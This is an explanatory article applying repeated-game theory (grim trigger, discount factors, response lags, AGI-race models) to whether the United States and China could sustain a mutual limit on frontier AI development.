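# The shadow of the future and discount rates in mutual AI restraint between rival states

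## How can the prospect of future dealings hold a US–China AI limit together?

The shadow of the future is the influence that expected later dealings have on what a state does now. The idea is part of the theory of repeated games, which studies parties who meet again and again, and it explains how two rivals can keep an agreement that nobody enforces. Each side holds back because it would lose more from reduced cooperation later than it would gain now by cheating. Economists developed the idea with competing firms in mind, and in the 1980s political scientists applied it to arms control and trade between states. It is now relevant to whether the United States and China could keep to limits on advanced artificial intelligence.

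Suppose the two governments agreed to cap the computing power used to train any one AI model. Restraint means keeping to such a limit, whether the two sides have agreed on it or only observe it tacitly. A breach means exceeding it, secretly or openly, while the other side still keeps to it. No court could order a government caught in a breach to comply, because neither country accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Each can also veto a United Nations Security Council resolution. The limit would therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each government would have to conclude, year after year, that it gained more by keeping the limit than by breaking it.

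### What the two governments have agreed so far

No US–China limit on AI exists yet, but the two countries' leaders meet regularly and have agreed on two modest arrangements. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Washington meeting produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Both appear under the seventh item in the official Chinese list of results, reprinted in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House announced the same two arrangements, though it used Trump's term "super intelligence" for the technology. *U.S. and China agree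 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody had made clear which incidents would warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written just before the White House published its terms, says the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

The November talks added few commitments that either side could break. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two countries to share practices for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with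 China* (2026) noted that the dialogue came without any commitment to slow AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

According to Bessent, the Shenzhen meeting produced one substantive understanding. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The same article reported that the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the leaders met. Neither government has explained how the understanding will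 work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### One round: the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why two governments might fail to agree on a limit that would suit them both. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners that gave it its name. In the AI version, the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing without knowing what the other will choose. The payoffs, with their usual values, are T = 5 for cheating alone, R = 3 for mutual restraint, P = 1 for mutual racing and S = 0 for being cheated. In each cell of the table, the American payoff comes first.

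| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraint. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. Racing is the better choice in both cases. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. Promises made beforehand do not help, because they do not change the payoffs in the table. Mutual racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

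These numbers are a convention, and nobody has measured the real ones. Not every question about AI has this payoff structure, either. Bessent said the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". If he is right, neither government wants a machine to launch a major attack, even when it can count on the other to abstain. T is then lower than R and the pledge needs no enforcement, which may be why it was easier to make. Development is a harder case. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." For a president who believes that, T is far higher than R. The analysts ABC News interviewed thought an AI catastrophe would hurt both countries, but they expected economic and military rivalry to prevent substantial cooperation for now.

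### Many rounds: the grim trigger condition

The dilemma changes once the two states expect to face it again. In a repeated game, players play the same game, called the stage game, round after round and remember what happened. A round might be a year or the interval between two inspections. Later payoffs count for less than present ones. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to the next round compared with this one. With δ = 0.8, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.4 today, and the same payoff two rounds away is worth 1.92. A state's δ reflects both its impatience and the chance that the relationship will end.

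Under a strategy known as grim trigger, each state keeps restraint until the first breach by either side, then races forever. If both states follow it, the limit holds as long as neither would do better by breaching.

A state that keeps restraint gets R in every round:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ)

(To see why the endless sum comes to this, call it V. Multiplying V by δ gives the same series without its first term, so V − δV = R.)

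A state that breaches gets T once. From the next round on the other side races, and since the best answer to racing is racing, the breaching state gets P for ever:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1−δ)

Restraint is worth keeping if the first sum is at least as large as the second:

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ), which is positive, gives:

R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP

Collecting the terms in δ on the left gives:

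δ(T−P) ≥ T−R

And dividing by (T−P) gives the condition:

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = δ*

The critical discount factor δ* is the smallest δ at which the threat of ending restraint can sustain it. With the usual payoffs, δ* = (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5. A breach gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round, and at δ = 0.5 the discounted losses add up to exactly 2, the same as the gain.

| δ | Value of keeping restraint | Value of a breach now | Better choice |
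|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | Breach |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | Equal |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | Restraint |

If a breach is not worthwhile today, it will not be worthwhile later either, because as long as both sides have kept restraint, every round looks the same as the first. The threat to race after a breach is credible because once each side expects the other to race, racing is in its own interest. No other threat would sustain restraint between states that give the future less weight. The worst a state can do to its rival in this game is race, which still lets the rival secure a payoff of 1 by racing too, and grim trigger already imposes that punishment for ever.

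The condition has to hold for each state separately, with that state's own payoffs and δ, so a patient China cannot make up for an impatient United States, or vice versa. A larger payoff from a breach also raises the δ required. If T were 9 and the other payoffs stayed the same, δ* would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The derivation also assumes that each side detects a breach and responds by the next round, which is a demanding assumption when the breach may be a training run inside a guarded data centre.

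### What the folk theorems show

This reasoning applies well beyond one strategy and one set of numbers. Game theorists in the 1950s already knew that endless repetition makes many outcomes stable, but none of them had published the result, so it became known as the "folk theorem". In a 1971 paper on competing firms, James Friedman proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than an equilibrium of the stage game would, by threatening to revert to that equilibrium. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended the result to any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. (With three or more players, they needed an extra technical condition so that those who carry out a punishment can be rewarded for it.) In the prisoner's dilemma both minimums equal P, so Friedman's version already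 covers mutual restraint.

Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that two players can sustain cooperation with temporary punishments. This matters for states because, under grim trigger, a single false alarm ends restraint for good. Suppose both sides answer a breach by racing for a fixed number of rounds and then return to restraint. With the usual payoffs, a two-round punishment deters a breach if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62. A three-round punishment lowers the requirement to about 0.54. Temporary punishments therefore require modestly more patience than grim trigger. The incident channel could help even without a limit on development, if the two governments used it to explain accidents before the other side read them as cheating. Bessent similarly described the purpose of the wider dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

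All of these results show only that mutual restraint is a possible equilibrium when δ is high enough. Racing in every round, regardless of what has happened before, is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, because a state that expects its rival to race forever can do no better than race as well. Endless other patterns lie between the two, including lopsided ones in which one side restrains itself more often than the other. The economist Franklin Fisher complained that for this reason the folk theorem cannot be used to predict what firms in a market will do. Similarly, a high δ is not enough to produce a US–China limit. Something else, such as negotiation, precedent or an obvious place to draw the line, has to lead the two sides to expect restraint from each other.

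A δ slightly above the threshold δ* satisfies the theorem but would do little to reassure a government that distrusts its rival. Suppose the government thinks that its rival either follows grim trigger or will race no matter what, and that it has to choose between the same two strategies. At δ = 0.8, grim trigger gains 6 over racing if the rival also follows grim trigger (15 against 9) and loses 1 if the rival always races, because the government gets S instead of P in the opening round. Restraint is then the better bet if the chance of a cooperative rival exceeds one in seven. At δ = 0.6 the gain shrinks to 1 and the chance has to reach one in two. At δ* itself, the government would have to be certain that its rival will cooperate. The payoff S does not appear in the formula for δ*, but it matters here because the worse it is to be cheated, the more trust a state needs before it starts.

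### Why a known last round undoes restraint

In the cases so far, the two states never reach a round that they know to be the last. Suppose instead that a limit runs for exactly ten years, one round a year, and both governments know nothing will follow it. In the tenth year there is no future cooperation to lose, so both race. In the ninth year each knows the other will race in the tenth whatever happens now, so both race then too. The same argument applies to the eighth year and to every earlier year, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. The length of the agreement makes no difference, so a limit of a hundred years would also unravel.

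If the relationship has a one-in-ten chance of ending after every round, instead of a fixed term, it still lasts ten rounds on average. But whenever either state considers a breach, there is a nine-in-ten chance of another round in which the other can punish it. If the chance of ending is the state's only reason to discount the future, its δ is 0.9, far above the threshold of 0.5, and restraint can hold from the start.

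Two results weaken the argument that cooperation unravels when both sides know when the game will end. In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson proved that a little doubt about whether the opponent is strictly rational can sustain cooperation until near the end of a long but finite game, because even a rational player gains by keeping that doubt alive. In 1985 Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna showed that cooperation need not unravel if the game played in each round has more than one equilibrium, since players can reward good behaviour by settling on the better one in the final rounds. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so this second result helps only if the stakes of AI turn out to have a different structure.

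Diplomats blur end dates by extending them. The trade truce between Washington and Beijing runs out on 10 January 2027 only because the two leaders extended it by two months in September, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported. As long as either side thinks another extension is likely, that date is not the last round. Trump attached a looser condition to the whole relationship when he told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (quoted by Ng). That expectation can last only while both men remain in office. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms was an attempt to make stability more durable than that.

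### From game theory to relations between states

The political scientist Robert Axelrod did more than anyone to bring this reasoning into the study of international relations. Around 1980 he invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The winner was Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Grim trigger, entered under Friedman's name, did worst among the programs that never cheated first, because it never cooperated again after an opponent cheated. Games in the first tournament lasted exactly 200 moves. In the second, Axelrod gave every move a small chance of being the last, so that nobody could plan for the final move, and tit for tat won again. His book *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) popularized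 the phrase "the shadow of the future". Its best-known historical case was the Western Front in the First World War, where units that faced each other across the same ground for months often avoided killing each other.

Kenneth Oye then edited *Cooperation under Anarchy* (1986), in which he and others, including Axelrod, applied the idea to security and economic relations. "Anarchy" here means only that no authority stands above states. Oye's opening essay traced the chances of cooperation to the payoffs, the length of the shadow of the future and the number of players. He added that the threat of future punishment works only if one round does not greatly alter the payoffs of the next, a condition that the calculation of δ* leaves out. Military budgets roughly meet this condition, because a state that overspends this year leaves its rival free to respond next year. A surprise attack does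 not meet it when attacking first brings a large advantage, because the attack changes what the victim can do afterwards. The attacker is then in something close to a single-round game, however long the two states have dealt with each other.

The answer to the central question depends on whether an AI breach would resemble the overspent budget or the surprise attack. Some people in AI and government expect advanced AI to bring a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the leader can impose its will and the other side can no longer retaliate or catch up. Does that prospect make the future count for so little that δ falls below the threshold, or does it make the prize for cheating so large that the threshold becomes too high to meet? What could the United States, China, or anyone else do to change δ or the threshold?

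## What sets how much a state's future counts?

Besides impatience and the chance that the relationship will end, the discount factor δ depends on how long a rival would take to answer a breach. Advanced AI could change the chance of an ending and the response time a great deal while leaving impatience alone. A formula separates the three:

δ = e^(−(r+h)Δ)

### Impatience, endings and the response lag

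Pure time preference, r, is the rate at which a government discounts a benefit only because it comes later. At r = 5% a year, Washington would value a guaranteed benefit next year at about 95% of the same benefit today.

The hazard rate h is the chance per unit of time that the relationship ends, given that it has not ended yet. A US–China limit might end because a crisis over Taiwan broke off all dealings, or because a third country's AI made a two-party cap pointless. With h = 0.5 a year, the relationship has a 61% chance of surviving any given year and lasts two years on average. Because h is a rate rather than a probability, it can exceed 1. With h = 3 a year, the relationship lasts four months on average. A leader's approaching departure or a forecast that AI will soon transform the rivalry can raise h.

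The response lag Δ is the time between a breach and the other side's effective response. If China secretly exceeded the cap in January and the United States resumed unrestricted training in October, Δ would be nine months. The relationship survives the lag with probability e^(−hΔ), and impatience multiplies the value of a payoff at the end of the lag by e^(−rΔ). The product of these two factors is δ.

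The lag replaces the "round" in the grim trigger calculation because a cheating state collects T for that long. With payoffs as annual flows, permanent restraint is worth R/(r+h). A breach brings T until the other side responds and P from then on, which is worth [(1−δ)T + δP]/(r+h). Restraint is therefore at least as good as a breach when R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, which is the same condition as for separate rounds.

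Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, used the same construction for two states that have to enforce an agreement themselves. His model has one discount rate, to which h can be added. He pointed out that if states could detect and answer a breach instantly, they would gain nothing in the short term by reneging, so enforcement would not be a problem.

### How long a lag can restraint bear?

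Taking logarithms of δ ≥ δ* gives a limit on the lag:

(r+h)Δ ≤ ln(1/δ*)

With the usual payoffs, δ* is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 0.693. The table shows the longest tolerable lag when r is 5% a year.

| Hazard rate h, per year | Average life of the relationship | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No end | 13.9 years |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 4.6 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 15 months |
| 1 | 1 year | 8 months |
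| 3 | 4 months | 2.7 months |

Ordinary impatience does very little to undermine mutual restraint. A government that discounted at 10% a year and expected the relationship to last could still tolerate a lag of almost seven years between a breach and the response. The hazard rate matters far more, but even a high one rules out restraint only when responses are slow. Two states that expect their dealings to last four months can keep a limit if each can detect and answer a breach within 11 weeks, but two that expect ten years of dealings cannot if a breach would go unanswered for five years.

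The larger prize of T = 9, which put δ* at 0.75, lowers the right-hand side to 0.288. At h = 0.5, this cuts the tolerable lag from 15 months to about six.

This arithmetic assumes that the relationship's end does not depend on who cheated and favours neither state. If each state receives a payoff at the end whatever it did before, that payoff adds the same amount to the value of restraint and the value of a breach, so it cancels out of the comparison. It does not cancel if a breach can bring about an ending that rewards the cheater.

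A constant h also implies that the expected time remaining never shrinks, however long the relationship has lasted. Fearon thought discount rates were a poor way to represent cooperation with a limited life, such as central banks' joint support for a currency, and preferred to model a date at which the gains disappear. The response lag also matters when the end date is known, because a breach in the final period of length Δ goes unanswered. A state with slow inspectors has a longer final period to worry about.

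### How long might an AI breach go unanswered?

An answer to a breach requires more than a suspicious satellite image. An American assessment of verification for the START nuclear treaty distinguished collecting information, judging the military significance of any cheating and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this reasoning to a US–China pause in frontier AI. He divides the lag into a detection delay and an implementation delay, the time needed to restart development after an alarm. Together they must be shorter than the time the cheating country needs to catch up with the paused leader. (If the agreed pause is due to end sooner, only the time left in it counts.)

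That deadline gets shorter as the pause goes on. In Gan's scenario, the follower country is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. These ideas run out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But both countries double their computing power every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. After a year of mutual restraint the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years 5.7. A rule that inspectors must detect any breach within a year would therefore work at the start of the pause but fail later. If the follower began cheating in month 12 and inspectors found out ten months afterwards, it would already have overtaken the leader.

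Under an AI limit, the lag Δ therefore has two ceilings, one set by patience and the other by catch-up time. At h = 0.5, the patience ceiling is 15 months, so catch-up time is the tighter constraint from the first day. At h = 3, the patience ceiling is 2.7 months and is the tighter constraint even after two years.

Detection can deter a breach without being certain. In Gan's example, restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Because a country that gets caught loses much more than a successful one gains, a 32% chance of discovery within the 12-month window is enough. At first, inspectors could take 31 months on average to find a breach. By month 24 they would have to average 15 months, but under the example's assumptions about monitoring costs, neither government would pay for anything faster than an 18-month average. Voluntary cooperation stops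 being possible at month 18.9.

The direction of these results is more reliable than the dates, because Gan chose illustrative payoffs and took the AI inputs from a scenario. His game also leaves out discounting, which would make even more monitoring necessary because a late discovery would hurt the cheater less. The example assumes that the leader would lose its strategic position if it fell behind during the pause. But in the same scenario, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, so a breach benefits the cheater only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

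### When a quick reaction does harm

So far we have assumed that each side can tell a real breach from a false alarm, which makes a shorter lag always better. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when they can't. It separates three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which players must stick to their actions, and a shorter delay before players receive accumulated information. With perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect, which is why the formula for δ can multiply r + h by Δ. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate still makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes make it harder when the interest rate is already low.

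Monitoring yields little evidence in a short interval. Suppose it turns up an average of one suspicious sign a year while both sides comply, and three a year while one of them cheats. If the first sign ends restraint for good, restraint has a 63% chance of collapsing within a year even if nobody cheats. Suppose instead that the two governments see the evidence only once a year, and end restraint only if there are four or more signs. The chance of a false alarm falls to 2% a year, and a breach that lasts all year still has a 35% chance of being detected.

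With the usual payoffs and r + h at 5% a year, both rules deter cheating. But if the first sign of cheating ends restraint, the discounted average payoff is only 1.1 a year, barely better than the 1 from racing. With the annual review, it is about 2.5. Punishments milder than permanent racing narrow the gap between the two rules but don't close it.

The advantage of waiting depends on a long horizon. When r + h rises to 55% a year, as in the table row where h = 0.5, the annual review no longer deters cheating, because a state gains more from a year of cheating than it expects to lose from a 35% chance of exposure. Reacting to the first sign of cheating still deters it. Two states with a short horizon may therefore have to accept this rule, even though it often ends restraint by mistake. Gan's catch-up times also limit how long states can wait for evidence, since a year-long review is already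 too slow after the first year of his pause.

Inspectors inside data centres would both shorten the response time Δ and give the United States and China better evidence of what the other is doing. Reacting faster to the same ambiguous satellite images would only shorten Δ. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a general bound on how strong the incentives to cooperate can be. The bound depends on the combination of discounting and monitoring precision, and on how much payoffs vary while cooperation lasts. Knowing that a government is patient is therefore of limited use without knowing how well it can monitor its rival.

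### Why nobody can look up a state's discount rate

Governments publish discount rates for judging dams and regulations, but no such figure exists for security, and a state's behaviour doesn't reveal one. A state that keeps a limit shows only that its δ is above its own δ*, which depends on payoffs that nobody has measured. A state that breaks a limit may be impatient, but it may also expect the relationship to end soon, expect its rival's inspectors to be slow, or value the prize highly.

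A state may not have a single discount rate. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reviewed the research on how people weigh the present against the future. They concluded that virtually every assumption of the standard model, which applies one constant rate to everything, fails to describe behaviour in at least some situations.

Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, apply findings about how people discount the future to international politics. People discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, small payoffs more than large ones, and gains more than losses. They also reverse their preferences as a date approaches. If leaders do the same, a government will give continued restraint more weight when it sees restraint as something it already has and could lose than when it sees it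 as a future gain. Leaders could also discount a future catastrophe less than the future effects of a tariff, because the stakes are larger.

Streich and Levy then applied a quasi-hyperbolic model to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this model the next round has a weight of βδ, the one after that βδ², and so on. The extra factor β, between 0 and 1, marks down everything that is not immediate. They found that cooperation becomes harder than Axelrod's work suggests. With grim trigger, the condition for restraint becomes:

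δ ≥ (T−R)/[(T−R) + β(R−P)]

With the usual payoffs, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain restraint rises from 0.5 when β = 1 to 0.67 when β = 0.5. At h = 0.5, this shortens the tolerable lag from 15 months to about nine.

This kind of discounting also makes a sincere promise unreliable. Suppose a government with δ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 is deciding today whether to keep the limit next year. Next year's temptation and the later losses are both in the future, so β reduces them equally and does not affect the decision. The threshold is 0.5, below the government's δ, so it honestly plans to comply. Next year the temptation is immediate, which raises the threshold to 0.67, and the government breaches. To handle such reversals, Chade and colleagues (2008), in *Repeated games with present biased preferences*, treated each player as a series of separate selves, each of which must find the plan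 worth following when its turn comes. A rival that understood this would consider what the other government will want when it can cheat, and give little weight to what it intends now.

Most of the evidence for bias towards the present comes from individuals making choices for themselves. A state's decision to break an AI limit would pass through ministries, intelligence agencies and military staffs, which might correct a leader's bias or add their own.

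Ronald Krebs and Aaron Rapport raised a different difficulty in *International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons* (2012). They drew on psychological research called construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly, in terms of goals, and about near events concretely, in terms of practical difficulties. Distance in time therefore changes what leaders notice about an outcome as well as how much weight they give it. Two presidents might readily endorse a cap that starts in five years because it would prevent a disaster. As the date approached, they would think more about foreign inspectors in their data centres and the cost of idle chips, and might back out even though neither had become less patient.

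## What changes if an AI breakthrough could end the game?

The calculations so far treat the end of the US–China relationship as an outside event that favours neither state. An AI breakthrough might instead settle the rivalry for good, whether through artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at most cognitive work, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them. A state that had broken the limit would then have a better chance of winning, and if it won, the loser could no longer punish it.

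### Why might breakout be too easy?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, dismissed hopes for a US–China safety treaty as fanciful in *The free world must prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that any arms control in a tight race would be "extremely unstable" because "breakout", or quickly exceeding the agreed limit, is too easy.

Aschenbrenner starts from the premise that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and thinks the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. Such an advantage would make T, the payoff from racing while the rival holds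 back, enormous. It would also weaken grim trigger, because a defeated state cannot carry out a threat to race forever. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that a state can build a nuclear weapon without using it, but that building AGI and "firing" it are the same action.

The second premise is that once AI systems do most AI research, the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take only months. A lead of months could therefore be enough to end the game. The victim of a breach would have to notice it and catch up within that time.

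Third, a breach has to be feasible. Aschenbrenner thinks China could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacked, and that a treaty-breaker could run a crash programme in secret. Good inspectors might catch it, but they have to be better when a successful breakout is worth more. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a breakout. If success were worth ten times as much and the other payoffs stayed the same, the chance would have to be 95%.

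The last premise is that a government which takes superintelligence seriously enough to accept a limit also understands what winning is worth, and expects its rival to understand it too. Each might then race out of fear that the other will, even if it would have preferred to comply.

Aschenbrenner contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a crash programme to build more would not have upset deterrence. If both sides had disarmed completely, the first to rebuild would have gained an overwhelming advantage. His conclusion therefore depends on how much a state can gain before the other side responds, and he limits it to a tight race and to the early phase around superintelligence. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he would offer China a deal. That deal would depend on American superiority, not on the threat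 of Chinese retaliation. An article in Lawfare argues instead that a truce makes more sense the closer the rivals are, because it can help both obtain transformative AI at about the same time and preserve the balance of power.

None of these premises establishes how often a state would win by cheating before its rival responded. A state that cheats this year will probably face the consequences next year if AGI is ten years away, but it may never face them if AGI is a few weeks away. Weighing the two possibilities requires a model in which AGI arrives with some probability.

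### A race that AGI can end in any round

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation report, models a repeated game that a breakthrough can end. In every round, two states each choose baseline development, which corresponds to restraint, or accelerated development, which means moving faster with less attention to risk. With probability p, the round passes without AGI and the game continues. With probability 1−p, one of the states develops AGI and the game ends.

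The first state to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives B, since it can also adopt the technology. If both develop at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower state is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either state was accelerating when AGI arrived, both also lose c, which represents shared dangers such as an AI that nobody controls.

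Suppose A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.25 and c = 0. If the states keep the same pace, each has an expected payoff of 60 from AGI. If one accelerates alone, its expected payoff rises to 80 and its rival's falls to 40. If both accelerate, each again expects 60. Without a shared cost, racing only moves payoffs from one state to the other.

If c is positive, mutual acceleration leaves both states worse off than mutual restraint. A single round is then a prisoner's dilemma as long as c is below (0.5−x)(A−B), which is 20 here. If c is higher, a state no longer gains by accelerating against a restrained rival, and mutual restraint can be an equilibrium even in one round. Mutual acceleration can also be an equilibrium, so the two states would still need some assurance about each other. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) makes the optimistic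 case that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

States also receive payoffs in rounds without AGI, because ordinary AI progress has economic value. Each state receives C if both restrain themselves and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it receives F and its rival receives E. With C = 3, D = 1, F = 5 and E = 0, these interim payoffs match the usual prisoner's dilemma, which makes it easy to see what the prospect of AGI adds.

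### How near can AGI be before grim trigger fails?

If both states keep restraint until AGI arrives, each can expect:

(A+B)/2 + [p/(1−p)]C

The first part is the average value of AGI, and p/(1−p) is the expected number of rounds before it comes. A state that breaches now, and faces mutual acceleration afterwards, can expect:

(1−p)[(1−x)A + xB − c] + p[F + (A+B)/2 − c + (p/(1−p))D]

Restraint is the better choice when the first value exceeds the second, which simplifies to:

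[p/(1−p)](C−D) + c > (1−p)(0.5−x)(A−B) + p(F−D)

The left side contains the extra interim returns from mutual restraint and the shared loss that restraint avoids. The right side contains the better chance of winning AGI, which matters only if AGI arrives during the breach, and the extra interim return from cheating, which matters only if it does not.

| p | Average wait for AGI | Left side | Right side | Restraint |
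|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 18 | 5.6 | Holds |
| 0.79 | 4.7 rounds | 7.4 | 7.4 | Turning point |
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 2 | 12 | Fails |

The model has no separate rate of impatience, so p serves as the discount factor δ. If A equalled B and there were no prize for being first, the condition would reduce to p > 0.5, the same threshold as in the ordinary repeated game. The prize raises the threshold to 0.79. When p is between those values, the future matters enough to sustain an ordinary limit, but the prize makes this one fail. Below 0.5, the limit would fail even without a prize because the horizon is too short.

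Restraint is harder to sustain when AGI is nearer, because fewer rounds remain in which to benefit from it and the round of the breach is more likely to decide everything. A longer wait can offset a larger prize, and the wait needed grows proportionally less than the prize. If the prize, A, rises tenfold to 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.92, and AGI has to be at least 12.6 rounds away on average instead of 4.7.

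As before, a round is the time a side takes to respond to a breach. Suppose AGI is two years away on average and the interim returns are annual amounts. Restraint then holds only if each side can respond within about three and a half months. With no prize for being first, they could take almost 17 months. Aschenbrenner's "too easy" therefore depends partly on how quickly inspectors detect a breach, and faster detection would weaken his claim even if the prize stayed as large as he thinks.

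A large enough shared loss from disaster, c, can also sustain restraint. At p = 0.5, setting c = 12 raises the left side from 2 to 14, which exceeds the 12 on the right. The loss counts in full however long AGI takes, because after a breach both states keep accelerating until it arrives. This calculation doesn't show whether states fear a shared disaster enough to hold back in practice.

### Can restraint postpone the end?

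In this model, accelerating makes a state more likely to win but does not bring AGI any sooner. The chance of arrival is 1−p in every round, whether both states hold back or both race, so restraint cannot delay AGI. This is an odd assumption to apply to a cap on computing power, which would exist largely to slow development.

Abraham and colleagues list eleven simplifications that future work could relax. They note that p might change as knowledge accumulates, that AGI might never arrive, and that the size of the costs and rewards might depend on what both states do. The list does not include the possibility that the states' choices affect when AGI arrives.

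The model is easy to change in this respect. Let p₁ be the chance that a round passes without AGI when both states restrain themselves, and p₂ the lower chance when either accelerates. The condition for restraint becomes:

[p₁/(1−p₁)]C − [p₂/(1−p₂)]D + c > (1−p₂)(0.5−x)(A−B) + p₂(F−D)

With c = 0 and the other numbers as before:

| Average wait under restraint | Average wait after a breach | Left side | Right side | Restraint |
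|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 2 rounds | 2 | 12 | Fails |
| 5 rounds | 2 rounds | 11 | 12 | Fails |
| 10 rounds | 2 rounds | 26 | 12 | Holds |
| 5 rounds | 5 rounds | 8 | 7.2 | Holds |

If racing would bring AGI in two rounds, restraint can sustain itself by extending the wait to at least 5.3 rounds. But slowing AGI can also undermine restraint, as the second and fourth rows show. Restraint barely holds when AGI is five rounds away whatever the states do. It fails when AGI is five rounds away under restraint but only two after a breach, because cheating also brings forward the date when the cheater benefits from its better odds. A limit that slows AGI only moderately can therefore be less stable than one that does not affect the date at all.

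Impatience matters more here than for an ordinary limit. AGI is worth 60 to each state in this example, so at a discount of 5% a round, waiting one more round loses a state 3, exactly what it gains from a round of restraint. In the third row of the table, permanent restraint would then be worth 60 and a breach about 70, so the limit would fail. With a shared cost of 12, it would narrowly hold, because restraint would be worth 60 and a breach 58.7. A government that sees AGI mainly as a benefit has reason to resent the delay, while one that sees accelerated AGI as dangerous gains from it.

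It is unclear how long the United States and China could postpone AGI. A limit on their training runs would leave other countries free to continue, and researchers could still find more efficient methods. If chip production continued during a pause, chips would also accumulate, as they do in Gan's scenario, so the longer the pause lasted, the sooner AGI could follow a breach. A limit that also covered chip production would do more to delay the point at which AGI could end the game.

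States might also be able to end the game whenever they choose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a game that continues until one side deploys AGI. The first to deploy takes nearly all the economic value if the system works as intended, but a misaligned system is catastrophic for everyone. A state that waits cannot count on another round, because its rival can end the game at any moment, so restraint lengthens the horizon only while both states keep to it.

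### Does a breach leave a lasting lead?

Another assumption in the RAND model makes restraint easier to sustain. If a breach does not produce AGI at once, the other state accelerates in the next round and both have an even chance again, so the cheater keeps no head start. But a country that had secretly trained a better AI model would still have it after inspectors found out, along with whatever its researchers had learned.

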